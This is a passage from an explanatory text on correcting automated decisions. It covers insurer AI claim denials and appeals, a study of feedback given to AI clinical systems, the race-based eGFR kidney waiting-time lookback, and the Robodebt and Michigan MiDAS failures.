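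According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not refuse it. If they can't tell whether a patient qualifies, they pass the case to one of about 122 doctors, who reviews the patient's clinical information individually. This division of labour is sensible in principle, because a nurse can approve care quickly but only a doctor can refuse it. How well it protects patients depends on what happens to a coordinator or doctor who keeps departing from the tool's estimate.

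On 9 March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) gave the plaintiffs access to documents that should help answer this. UnitedHealth had to disclose how it had evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and doctors since November 2017. The judge also considered the company's employee training relevant, along with what it told employees about policy changes involving AI. UnitedHealth also had to produce documents showing what it designed nH Predict to do, including whether it meant the tool to replace doctors' decisions, and how its internal AI review board oversaw the tool. It did not have to disclose the source code, data, rules or medical guidelines.

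The order concerns evidence and doesn't decide whether UnitedHealth did anything wrong. It mentions a Senate investigation which found that the company's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict, but a higher rate doesn't show which refusals were mistaken. The judge gave the company until 29 April to hand over the documents (Hilton, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*). By September the case had reached the expert evidence stage, and a *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts.

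An outsider checking a review process could start with the same list. The source code would show how nH Predict produces an estimate, but a bonus scheme or a disciplinary record would show more about whether staff felt free to disagree with it.

### What a correction has to contain

A reviewer who finds an error also has to report it, sometimes to a system that will keep making decisions about the same person. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how much information such a report needs to include.

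One study replayed 300 medical cases to AI systems one stage at a time. Of these, 96 came from heart patients at a Chinese hospital, 96 from heart patients at an American one, and 108 were teaching cases. Seven systems worked on the Chinese cases, and four of those seven also worked on the rest. At each stage, the system received only the results that doctors could have had by then, and it recommended tests, treatment and whether to send the patient home. An AI judge graded every decision, and clinicians graded a sample to correct the AI judge's figures.

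In the Chinese cases, 55.2 per cent of the replays that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one earlier decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. The most common error was leaving out something urgent. A reviewer who checked only the final diagnosis would have missed these errors.

To test corrections, Chen and colleagues stopped each replay at the system's first serious error and restarted it from that point four times. The system received one of the following:

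- no feedback
- a bare rejection, telling it that its decision had not been accepted and that it should reconsider
- a structured correction that set out the problem, the right action and the clinical reasons
- the same correction in ordinary prose

Clinicians then judged the next two decisions for 150 of these errors, without knowing which feedback the system had received.

| Feedback | Error gone at the next stage | New potentially unsafe problem within two stages |
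|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Bare rejection | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Structured correction with reasons | 73.6% | 30.2% |

A bare rejection hardly helped, since almost as many errors disappeared with no feedback. The prose version of the correction resolved 72.6 per cent of errors, so the format made little difference. Giving reasons also raised the rate of *defensible recovery* from 15.0 to 56.0 per cent. A recovery is defensible if the error is gone and the next decision is at least reasonable and carries no serious risk.

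The last column of the table is worrying. Of every 100 errors that received a structured correction, about 74 disappeared, but in only about 40 of those cases did the recovery stay safe throughout the next two stages. In 21 a new potentially unsafe problem followed, and in the other 13 the new decision still wasn't defensible.

Chen and colleagues suspect that systems keep following a correction after the facts have changed. Suppose a reviewer tells the system to start a blood thinner because the patient shows no sign of bleeding, and the next day's blood test suggests a bleed. If the system still relies on yesterday's reason, it will do harm. Consistent with this, claims that the current evidence didn't support made up 21 per cent of the new problems after a structured correction and 13 per cent after a bare rejection. But such claims account for only about a third of the extra problems,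 roughly calculated, so most of the increase needs another explanation.

The records were replayed, so no patient received the recommended care, and "unsafe" is the clinicians' judgment of what could have happened. The system couldn't get results for tests that the real doctors never ordered, even when requesting them was sensible. An AI model wrote the corrections, and the clinicians rated 72 per cent of them valid. They confirmed only 84 of the 150 supposed errors, but among those 84 the structured correction still outperformed the bare rejection by 54 percentage points. A claims clerk might do better than the software did with a bare rejection, because a clerk can call the reviewer and ask what was wrong.

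For the woman with the broken hip, "appeal upheld, please reprocess" would be a bare rejection. If the insurer ran her case again with the same file, it would get 42 per cent again. A useful correction would say:

| Part | What the reviewer writes |
|---|---|
| What was wrong | The file says that she lived in a nursing home before her fall. |
| What is right, and how we know | She lived in her own home. Her tenancy agreement and her daughter confirm it. |
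| What to do | Approve four weeks of inpatient rehabilitation, starting today. |
| Why | With the right address, the estimate is 61 per cent, which is above our threshold of 50. |
| When to look again | In one week, or at once if her condition changes. |

### One reviewer, several, or an outsider

A single reviewer is cheapest and usually fastest, but the result can depend heavily on who the reviewer is. In a pilot for that audit, ten people with clinical backgrounds assessed the same 50 AI decisions. Chen and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.28 on whether a decision contained an error and 0.16 on whether it could cause moderate or severe harm.

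A panel evens out such differences only if its members think independently. In the mammogram experiment, moderately experienced radiologists were right 24.8 per cent of the time when the AI suggestion was wrong. If three of them voted on each of these images and their mistakes were otherwise unrelated, the majority would be right only about 15 per cent of the time. Voting helps when each member is usually right, but it makes a group less reliable than a single member when something has misled most of them.

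In the main part of the audit, three people scored each decision separately, and a senior physician settled the roughly 23 per cent of cases in which the scores differed widely or a scorer raised a serious dispute. When senior physicians checked a random sample of the other decisions, they changed whether a decision counted as unacceptable or potentially unsafe in only 2 per cent of cases. They could see the first three scores, which may have made them more inclined to agree. An insurer could similarly reserve its most senior doctors for disputed cases.

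Someone from outside the company can question assumptions that its own staff share. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor insured through Cigna, appealed when the company refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. A different Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, even though the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An independent reviewer then found the test justified, and Cigna paid. One case can't show how often outsiders reach better decisions, but it does show that getting an outside decision can be slow, since this one came seven months after the test.

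In *blind second review*, the reviewer decides before seeing what the system or the first reviewer concluded. The evidence for it is indirect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy well below its usual level and correct advice raised it greatly. Hiding the advice prevents errors caused by wrong advice but also loses the benefit of correct advice, so it makes sense to show it after the reviewer has recorded their own view. None of the studies above tested this on appeals.

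Appeals also make blinding difficult, because reviewers know that the insurer must have refused the request. Mixing in some requests that the insurer approved would remove this clue, but it would take more of the reviewers' time, and someone would have to remove references to the refusal from each letter of objection before they read it.

### A procedure for the insurer

The following procedure suits decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as refusing rehabilitation. For a dispute over a small bill, one independent reviewer with the right documents may be enough.

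1. **Assign the case.** A reviewer who had no part in the refusal receives the facts and the woman's evidence. The screen hides the model's estimate.
2. **Look outside the file.** The reviewer checks the disputed fact with somebody who would know, such as her daughter, and asks the physiotherapist how she is doing.
3. **Decide provisionally.** He writes down his decision and the fact that matters most to it.
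4. **Compare.** The screen now shows the model's estimate. If he changes his mind, he records what persuaded him.
5. **Settle disagreements.** If he still wants to refuse care that her own doctor recommends, a second reviewer from outside the company decides without seeing his conclusion. The insurer sets a deadline for this that falls before the refusal takes effect.
6. **Send the correction.** The message contains all five parts of the table above. It goes to the hospital as well as the claims department, so that both can correct their records.
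7. **Check that it worked.** Two days later, someone rings the ward to ask whether the rehabilitation has started and runs the model again to see whether the address is still right. A week later, they ring again to ask whether anything has changed that makes the correction out of date.

The follow-up should be a named person's job, with time set aside for it. In the audit, new problems appeared within the next two decisions, when a reviewer paid per case would already have moved on to another file. If the woman is still on the surgical ward on Wednesday because the rehabilitation unit has no bed, the insurer has corrected its records but she still isn't getting the treatment. The person making the call therefore needs the authority to find her a place elsewhere.

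## Estimating hidden errors, changing the rule and repairing past decisions

The woman with the broken hip is now in rehabilitation, and the insurer has closed her case. But the hospital's discharge form still has a single box for where a patient lived before a fall, so the next person who spent two weeks in a nursing home may get the same refusal. Others may already have been refused and never appealed. The appeals staff can't tell the insurer how many, because they hear only from people who object.

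### Insurers that reverse almost every refusal they reconsider

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examines requests for short stays in skilled nursing facilities, which provide nursing and therapy after a patient leaves hospital. In June 2024, 19 Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12 per cent of these requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of the decisions they reconsidered.

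NaviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary whose nH Predict tool is the subject of a lawsuit, handled half of the requests. It refused 14 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent for insurers that handled requests themselves and 9 per cent for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of the naviHealth refusals that were appealed.

The pattern extends beyond nursing care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, in full or in part. Patients and providers appealed 11.5 per cent of these refusals, and 80.7 per cent of the appeals succeeded at least partly. This left about 380,000 full or partial reversals and 3.6 million unappealed refusals. Each percentage point of error among the unappealed refusals would mean another 36,000 wrong decisions.

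An insurer that reverses nearly every refusal it reconsiders has good reason to change how it decides requests. UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7 per cent of the nursing-facility refusals that people appealed. Yet two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) pointed out in a letter to the company that it had refused 12.6 per cent of nursing-facility requests in 2022 and 12.9 per cent in June 2024. The company seems to have corrected individual decisions without correcting the rule behind them. However, these figures compare a full year with a single month, and the company may have improved since the industry promised in June 2025 to simplify prior authorisation.

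Contracting out can help explain why companies learn so little from reversals. When naviHealth refuses a request and an insurer reverses the refusal, the people who learn about the mistake work for a different company from those who made it. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* reports that patients waited six days on average for an appeal and that 17 per cent of appeals took ten days or more. LeadingAge represents providers, who earn money from stays in skilled nursing facilities, but the times come from the inspector general.

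A low overturn rate isn't necessarily better, since an insurer could reach zero by rejecting every appeal. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, a companion report, found that the 19 insurers together reversed 43 per cent of the refusals of inpatient rehabilitation that people appealed, with individual insurers ranging from 14 to 86 per cent. The insurer at 14 per cent may make better first decisions, or its reviewers may be harder to persuade.

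### Counting the mistakes that nobody appealed

The nursing-facility figures work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| The insurer refused | 120 |
| Someone appealed the refusal | about 22 |
| The insurer reversed it | about 20.5 |
| Nobody appealed the refusal | about 98 |

Between 17 and 99 per cent of refusals were wrong, depending on how many of the 98 that nobody appealed were wrong. Narrowing this range by applying the 95 per cent overturn rate to everyone would be a mistake, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

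A random audit can estimate how many unappealed refusals were wrong. In an invented example, auditors fully review 100 randomly chosen refusals that nobody appealed and find 40 wrong. At that rate, about 39 of the 98 unappealed refusals were wrong. Adding the 20.5 reversals gives about 60 wrong refusals out of 120, or half. Appeals would have corrected only about a third of the wrong refusals.

In general, if *a* is the share of refusals that people appeal, *v* is the overturn rate and *u* is the share of unappealed refusals that are wrong:

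share of refusals that are wrong = *a* × *v* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

In this example, the estimated share of all refusals that were wrong is 0.18 × 0.95 + 0.82 × 0.40, or about 50 per cent. With a sample of 100, the 40 per cent figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so the overall share is probably between 42 and 58 per cent.

The formula counts every reversal as a mistake. Insurers object that many reversals happen because a clinic sends a document it first left out, and KFF accepts that this is possible. If half the reversals in the example had that cause, and auditors counted only refusals that were wrong given the documents the insurer had at the time, the total would fall from 60 to about 50. But those patients were entitled to the care all along, and if clinics keep leaving out the same document, the request form probably needs changing. Auditors should therefore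 record separately whether the refusal was correct given the documents and whether the patient qualified for the care. They also need to use the same definition of an error for appealed and unappealed cases before adding them together.

The invented figure of 40 per cent could be much too high. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) examined a random sample of 250 refusals, covering all kinds of care, from 15 large insurers in one week of June 2019. Reviewers found that 13 per cent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Advantage Plans Wrongly Denied Prior Auth, Payment Requests, Fed Report Shows* converts this to 1,631 of nearly 12,300 refusals that week.

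KFF's figures for 2019 show that people appealed 7.5 per cent of refusals and won more than eight in ten appeals, so insurers reversed at least 6 per cent of all refusals. If the auditors would also have judged those reversed refusals wrong, another 7 per cent of all refusals were wrong but not appealed. That is about one in 13 unappealed refusals, compared with more than eight in ten appealed ones. The two sets of reviewers may have applied different standards, and refusals of nursing care may be wrong more often than average. The inspector general plans to examine a sample of case files on care after hospital, which could replace the invented number with a measured one.

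### When reversals should reopen a rule

An insurer can't learn much from a count of reversals unless it knows why they happened. Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher whom Connole (2026), in *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*, interviewed, proposes that every reversal should come with an explanation. A short list of reasons would be enough to send each problem to the right place:

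| Why the reviewer reversed the refusal | What to examine |
|---|---|
| A fact in the file was wrong | The form or database that supplied it |
| A document arrived late | Whether the request form asks for it clearly |
| Staff or software misapplied the rule | Training, code or the contractor |
| The rule gave the wrong answer | The rule, its threshold or its target |
| The patient's condition changed | Usually nothing |

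The insurer also has to decide in advance how many reversals will force it to review a rule, because a manager who decides afterwards can always dismiss the latest reversals as bad luck. Suppose it expects to reverse one in ten appealed refusals even when a rule is sound. It would then expect two reversals in 20 appeals about the same rule, and might set the trigger at six. A sound rule would reach that trigger about 1 per cent of the time, while a rule whose refusals are reversed half the time would reach it about 98 per cent of the time. An insurer that checks 200 sound rules this way each month would open about two unnecessary reviews, which is tolerable.

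This works only if the insurer counts reversals separately for each rule and each contractor. Otherwise, six reversals caused by one badly worded form would go unnoticed among a thousand other appeals. Regulators have the same problem, because CMS collects only totals for each insurance contract, and KFF can't tell which kinds of care insurers refuse most. The inspector general recommended that CMS collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed, and the recommendation is still open, with an update due on 7 December 2026. CMS has begun a pilot that collects more detail and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027.

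Some faulty rules will never trigger an audit through appeals because the people they harm don't appeal, so a large gap in outcomes between groups should trigger one too. The 19 insurers refused 40 per cent of nursing-facility requests for people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11 per cent for everyone else. LeadingAge reports that some insurers thought these patients could have therapy back at their nursing home, and that others doubted whether people with severe conditions could take part in daily therapy. Either reason could be right for a particular patient, but a patient wrongly recorded as a nursing home resident would face the same doubts. An insurer with a gap this wide should therefore check the records as well as the reasoning.

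A single objection should also be enough to prompt a review if it exposes a fault that must affect other people, as the woman's did. There is no need to wait for five more people to break a hip before examining the discharge form.

Each review needs a deadline and a named owner with the power to change the rule. If a contractor is at fault, its contract with the insurer should require it to make the change. Otherwise the insurer can go on correcting the contractor's mistakes one appeal at a time, as some insurers appear to have been doing, judging by the 97 per cent figure.

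Before releasing a new version, the insurer should run it on old requests for which auditors have already established the right answer. Suppose it adds a box for temporary stays, retrains the model and tries it on 1,000 of these old requests. Nine refusals become approvals, eight of them correctly. But retraining has also shifted other estimates, and three correct approvals become refusals. The new version makes four fewer mistakes overall, but three patients would be refused care they would have received under the old one. The developers should find out why before the insurer uses the new version on real requests.

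After the revised rule is released, appeals may fall because the rule has improved or because people have given up appealing. Repeating the audit of unappealed refusals would show which.

### Why appeals alone make poor training data

Each reversal on appeal supplies a corrected answer, which developers could automatically add to the records and use to retrain the model. But every wrong refusal that nobody appealed would still be recorded as correct.

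Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses the same number of patients who have a relative to help them and patients who have nobody:

| | Patients with help | Patients without help |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly refused | 400 | 400 |
| Appealed and won | 120 | 20 |
| Still recorded as correct refusals | 280 | 380 |

In the corrected records, 12 per cent of the first group's refusals are recorded as mistakes, but only 2 per cent of the second group's. A model trained on these records will learn to approve more people like those in the first group. Neighbourhood or choice of hospital may be a good enough stand-in for having helpful relatives, so the model doesn't need a field for that. Next year, the second group will get most of the wrong refusals and will still be less likely to appeal. Yaver notes that older people with cognitive decline may find it especially hard to appeal.

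Training only on appealed cases causes a different error. If 95 per cent of appeals end in approval, the model will learn to approve almost everyone. In the nursing-facility example, it would treat about 114 of the 120 refusals as mistakes, whereas the estimate from the invented audit was 60.

Developers can try to correct the records by giving more weight to successful appeals from groups that seldom appeal. If 30 per cent of wrongly refused patients in the first group appeal and win, dividing their 120 successful appeals by 0.30 gives the true figure of 400 wrongly refused patients. For the second group, dividing 20 by 0.05 also gives 400. But the insurer can't know these percentages without an audit to find out how many unappealed refusals were wrong. The method also can't be used for a group in which nobody appeals, because there are no successful appeals to weight.

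Since the insurer needs the audit anyway, it should add the audited cases to the training data. If auditors check a random 100 of 1,800 unappealed refusals, each audited case represents 18 refusals and should be weighted accordingly, so that people who never appealed influence the model in proportion to their numbers.

The same bias affects rankings of insurers. KFF found that members appealed 1.6 per cent of refusals at Kaiser, an insurer that generally runs its own hospitals, and 19.9 per cent at CVS Health. Kaiser reversed 51 per cent of the refusals it reconsidered, or about 8 in every 1,000 of all its refusals. On average, the insurers reversed about 93 in every 1,000. Kaiser's lower figure doesn't show that its refusals were more accurate, because members appealed so few of them.

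### A formula that made kidneys look healthier

Correcting a rule protects people in the future but does not help those it has already harmed. Repairing that harm requires a *lookback*, a search of past decisions for the people affected. US transplant hospitals have carried out a large lookback for Black patients waiting for kidneys.

Doctors use a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. This estimate is called the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, and a lower figure means worse kidney function. In 1999 researchers published an equation that also included race. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* that this equation raised every Black patient's result by 21 per cent, on the theory that Black people have more muscle on average. Later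 equations raised Black patients' results by 16 or 8 per cent.

Adults on the kidney waiting list start building up waiting time when their eGFR falls to 20 or when they begin regular dialysis. Because Black patients' results were increased by 21 per cent, a Black patient's result reached 20 only when the unadjusted figure had fallen to 20 ÷ 1.21, or about 16.5. For someone losing two points a year, that is a delay of about 21 months. Waiting time counts heavily in the ranking, so the patient would stay behind people with equally sick kidneys.

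In *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021) studied 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease and confirmed that estimates without the race adjustment reached the threshold sooner. They also found that common estimates matched direct measurements of kidney function rather poorly, so removing race took out one known error but still left an imprecise estimate.

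The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules for transplants, banned race-based formulas from 27 July 2022. The ban was not retroactive, so a patient who had already lost two years did not get them back.

### Designing the search

On 5 January 2023, the network ordered every kidney programme to search its records and restore lost waiting time. *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate* (Poff, 2022) explains how the network's committees reached the main decisions.

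The committees had first planned to make the search voluntary because they expected large hospitals to object to the work. The most frequent public comment was that it should be compulsory, since a patient's place in the queue shouldn't depend on whether their hospital volunteered, and the committees agreed.

To qualify, a candidate needed a past test result that was above 20 with the race adjustment but would have been 20 or below without it. A result of 22 that became 19 counted, but one of 14 that became 11 didn't, because the patient was already below 20 under the old formula. Hospitals could submit a laboratory report that showed both figures, or an old result with a new calculation. Waiting time would then run from the date of that test, even if it came before the patient joined the list. The committees considered but rejected giving everyone the same amount of time, because individual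 losses varied so much.

Some committee members wanted to leave out patients who had qualified through dialysis, arguing that late referral can affect people of any race. The committees included these patients because the formula could have caused the late referral. They also required hospitals to notify every candidate, so that patients could come forward with their own documents.

Hospitals had a year to carry out the order. The committees thought six months was too short, but they needed a deadline to be able to enforce the order. A working group had favoured making each hospital submit a list of all its Black candidates, showing whom it had found eligible and ineligible. That would have required another round of public comment, so the committees required only a signed statement that the hospital had finished.

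This allowed a faster start but made it less clear who was missed. *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report* (Howell, 2024) records that all 230 active programmes had signed by 4 January 2024. The network had processed 14,701 changes for 13,528 patients. Another 781 were marked as not processed, some because dates or laboratory values were missing. There were only 98 changes in January 2023 and 47 in February, before a peak of 2,320 in June. Delay mattered because patients could die or become too ill for a transplant while their hospital was still looking.

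### What the restored time achieved

By June 2025, 21,119 kidney transplant candidates had received waiting time back, with a median of 1.7 years and a total of about 51,000 years, according to HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026). The figures come from a March 2026 evaluation by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues. It used an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend before a change and then looks for a jump when the change happens.

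The transplant rate jumped by 5.3 per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. Among everyone else it rose by 0.6, which was not statistically significant. Both rates then declined gradually at the same pace, so Black candidates appear to have kept their relative gain.

Other candidates apparently did not lose out, even though restoring one person's place in a queue pushes others back. Black candidates made up 31.1 per cent of those studied, so if every extra kidney had come from the other candidates, the others' transplant rate should have fallen by about 2.4 per 1,000. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that the overall transplant rate rose during the study, which may have hidden a small loss. Even if the people who moved down did lose something, they had been ahead partly because the old formula held others back, which is a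 good argument for the repair.

Hospitals weren't chosen at random to restore time, so something else that helped Black candidates in early 2023 could explain part of the jump. Two other findings make this less likely. ConsultantLive's *Rewriting Race Based eGFR Equation Changed Kidney Transplant Access* reports a rise in kidneys from deceased donors but no significant change in kidneys from living donors, which aren't allocated by waiting time. *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports a rise for Black adults in a separate analysis comparing them with similar candidates of other races.

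Lyden and colleagues found no apparent difference between the two groups in how deaths on the list changed. Most people with restored time were still waiting at the time of the analysis, so a benefit could appear later. Of the 21,119 candidates with restored time, 7,484 had received a kidney by June 2025, but some of them would have received one anyway.

### Who got nothing back

Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any time. Many of the rest had no record that could prove they had lost time, including people who first learned of their illness when their kidneys failed and they needed emergency dialysis. Others probably qualified, but their hospital couldn't find the evidence.

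Obayemi and colleagues followed what happened at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, where the network had identified 274 Black candidates to check:

| Result | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Received time back | 109 |
| No qualifying laboratory record found | 104 |
| Removed from the list before the check | 26 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

Almost as many people missed out because they had no record as got time back. Some of the 104 may never have had a qualifying result, but others had probably been tested at clinics or emergency departments whose files Northwestern couldn't see. Obayemi and colleagues also cite reports that some clinics and health systems had erased old race-based results. This destroyed patients' proof that the biased number had harmed them, though whoever erased the results may have thought they were removing bias.

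*A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026) describes work by Jesse Schold, a transplant researcher who found that hospitals varied in how many candidates received credit for waiting time. He suggests that patients with better access to care probably also had better access to old test results. If so, the repair worked least well for people who had already had the worst care, much as a model trained on appeals does least for people who can't appeal.

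Hospitals could give patients a guide to requesting old results, or a script for telephoning a former dialysis centre, as Obayemi and colleagues suggest. If a record no longer exists, the network could allow a modest standard credit. A quarter of the changes in the first year were for 0.9 years or less, so 0.9 years would be a cautious amount. The credit would give some people priority they hadn't lost, which would disadvantage others in the queue. That seems easier to defend when a health system destroyed the record than when the patient never had the test.

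The network has since tightened the procedure, with new rules taking effect on 10 September 2025 (OPTN, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, 2025). In the briefing of the same name, Poff (2025) explains that hospitals must write down how they confirm a candidate's race and which sources they search for old results. They must also tell candidates whether they found supporting documents and, within ten business days of hearing back, whether the network accepted the request. Confirming race matters because a Black patient recorded as White in the computer system would never come up for review.

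People who never reached the list are harder to help. According to HRSA, the federal agency responsible for the network, hospitals must still check every newly registered candidate, so a patient who joins next year can still recover waiting time. But the formula also delayed referrals to specialists, and restored waiting time can't help someone who died before being referred. In ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates*, the nephrologist Garimella says that getting onto the list remains the challenge for Black patients and others.

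Other institutions may soon face similar work. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of medical specialties and institutions that have moved away from race-based tools. Each could check which patients its old tool had turned away.

### Running a lookback

The kidney search suggests an order of work for other institutions, and the records they should start keeping long before they need them.

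| Step | Records needed | In the kidney lookback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop anyone deleting old results | Each decision, its inputs and the version of the rule | Some clinics erased race-based results |
| Define who lost out | Old and new rules that staff can run on the same facts | Above 20 on the old formula, 20 or below on the new |
| Find them | Contact details, including for people who have left | Hospitals searched only their waiting lists |
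| Look for evidence | A list of outside organisations that may hold it | Hospitals chose their own sources |
| Restore what they lost | The date on which each person would have qualified | Waiting time ran from that date |
| Tell them the result | Copies of letters, and a way to send in more evidence | Patients could supply their own documents |
| Count who got nothing, and why | A result for everyone checked | Hospitals signed a statement but sent no list of people they ruled out |

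The first step has to come before the new rule takes effect, because developers may delete the old model and its scores once they replace it. Nobody could then work out whose decision would have been different.

An institution worried about the cost of correcting past decisions can use a sample to estimate how many were wrong. Suppose the insurer has refused 5,000 rehabilitation requests from patients it recorded as living in nursing homes. It checks 200 at random and finds that 24 of the patients were only there temporarily and would have qualified with the right address. That is 12 per cent, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so between 375 and 825 people probably lost care because of the form. At half an hour a file, checking all 5,000 would take 2,500 hours. The insurer could shorten this by first rerunning the model with "own home" in every file and setting aside those it would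 still refuse, since the wrong address didn't decide those cases.

The insurer can't repair every mistaken refusal by approving the original request. The kidney network could restore waiting time because a place in a queue keeps its value, but someone who needed rehabilitation last March may have learned to walk without it, or may no longer be able to learn. The insurer could refund families who paid for the care themselves and offer everyone else a new assessment, with treatment if it would still help. It would have to consider compensation for patients whom treatment can no longer help and for the families of those who have died. It should also write to all these people without being asked, because most of them have no reason to suspect the refusal was a mistake.

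## Limiting, stopping and reversing systems that act without asking

A lookback can return money or a place in a queue, but it can't return a flat somebody lost or undo the effects of the wrong drug. The risk of such losses is greatest under delegated execution, because the system may act before the affected person knows there was a decision. The institution therefore has to be able to correct an act before, during and after it.

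Errors are harder to contain when a system acts quickly. If software issues 2,000 penalties a week, 5 per cent of them are wrong and the institution takes 12 weeks to stop the software, 1,200 people will have received a wrong penalty. Either halving the error rate or stopping the software in six weeks would spare 600 of them.

### Robodebt's averaged incomes

Australia's Robodebt scheme checked for benefit overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. As The Conversation explains, this assumed stable earnings, which many part-time workers and students don't have. The law required the department to use a person's actual earnings in each fortnight.

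For example, a student might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claim benefit for the other half, when she earns nothing. Under an invented but typical rule, the benefit is $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above $200, so she is entitled to the full $600. The software divides her annual income of $26,000 by 26 and counts $1,000 as income in every fortnight, which would reduce her benefit to $200. It calculates that she owes $400 for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, or $5,200, when she owes nothing.

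Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how recipients had to search for bank statements and payslips from several years earlier to disprove their debts, although the department had the power to obtain these documents itself.

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023), an average of nearly $2,000 each.

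The Robodebt scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to an official summary of the Royal Commission's report, but the government kept raising debts from averaged income alone for almost three more years. In 2020 it settled a class action, which The New Daily puts at $1.2 billion, and cut to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. A pause in 2016 would have cost little by comparison. The scheme pursued overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes, so collection could have waited another month while someone checked a sample of the debts.

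### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with fraud accusations. The University of Michigan's STPP program (2024) traces the agency's MiDAS system to the recession, when the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion and the state's auditor found that it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. An agency under that pressure will watch how much money it recovers, and that total includes money collected through false accusations that nobody contests.

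MiDAS decided cases without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015. Government Technology reports that some of these cases dated back to 2007, and that the documents needed to check old claims often no longer existed. People lost wages and tax refunds to penalties.

The agency later reviewed its findings in several batches, which overlap and cover different kinds of case:

| Cases | Share found wrong |
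|---|---|
| Findings the state reviewed in 2016 | 93% |
| 14,454 findings with some staff involvement | 47.5% |
| More than 62,000 penalties that nobody appealed | About 70% |

The first figure comes from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) and the second from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017). Staff may have caught some errors or handled different cases, but almost half the findings they were involved in were still wrong. Averaging was a problem here too, as the agency had averaged people's quarterly wages in 72 per cent of the reversals in that batch.

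The last row matters most for people who never objected. WKAR (2017) reported that the state had reversed about 44,000 of these penalties, was refunding $20.8 million, and had dropped criminal charges against 186 people. Many of those accused may have had no real chance to appeal. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency had not given accused people proper notice in 2014, so they couldn't appeal in time. A right to object within 30 days doesn't help someone who first learns of the accusation when her tax refund fails to arrive.

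### An insulin pump that its user can overrule

Some systems have to act without asking. A person with type 1 diabetes needs insulin day and night, and automated insulin delivery adjusts the dose while they sleep. A sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes, an algorithm predicts how it will change, and a pump delivers more or less insulin. Most of these systems still rely on the user to enter meals.

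In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) compared one such system with a sensor and an ordinary pump in 168 people. Users of the automated system increased their time in the target range from 61 to 71 per cent, while the other group stayed at 59 per cent. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low glucose, but one person using the automated system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin.

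The loop has the same weakness as the thermostat by the radiator. If the sensor reads 40 points too high and the pump aims for 110, the pump will hold the user's real glucose near 70, about where low glucose begins. But the user may feel shaky, and can check with a finger-prick test, suspend the pump and eat some sugar. The user has independent evidence and a control within reach, which Robodebt's recipients did not have.

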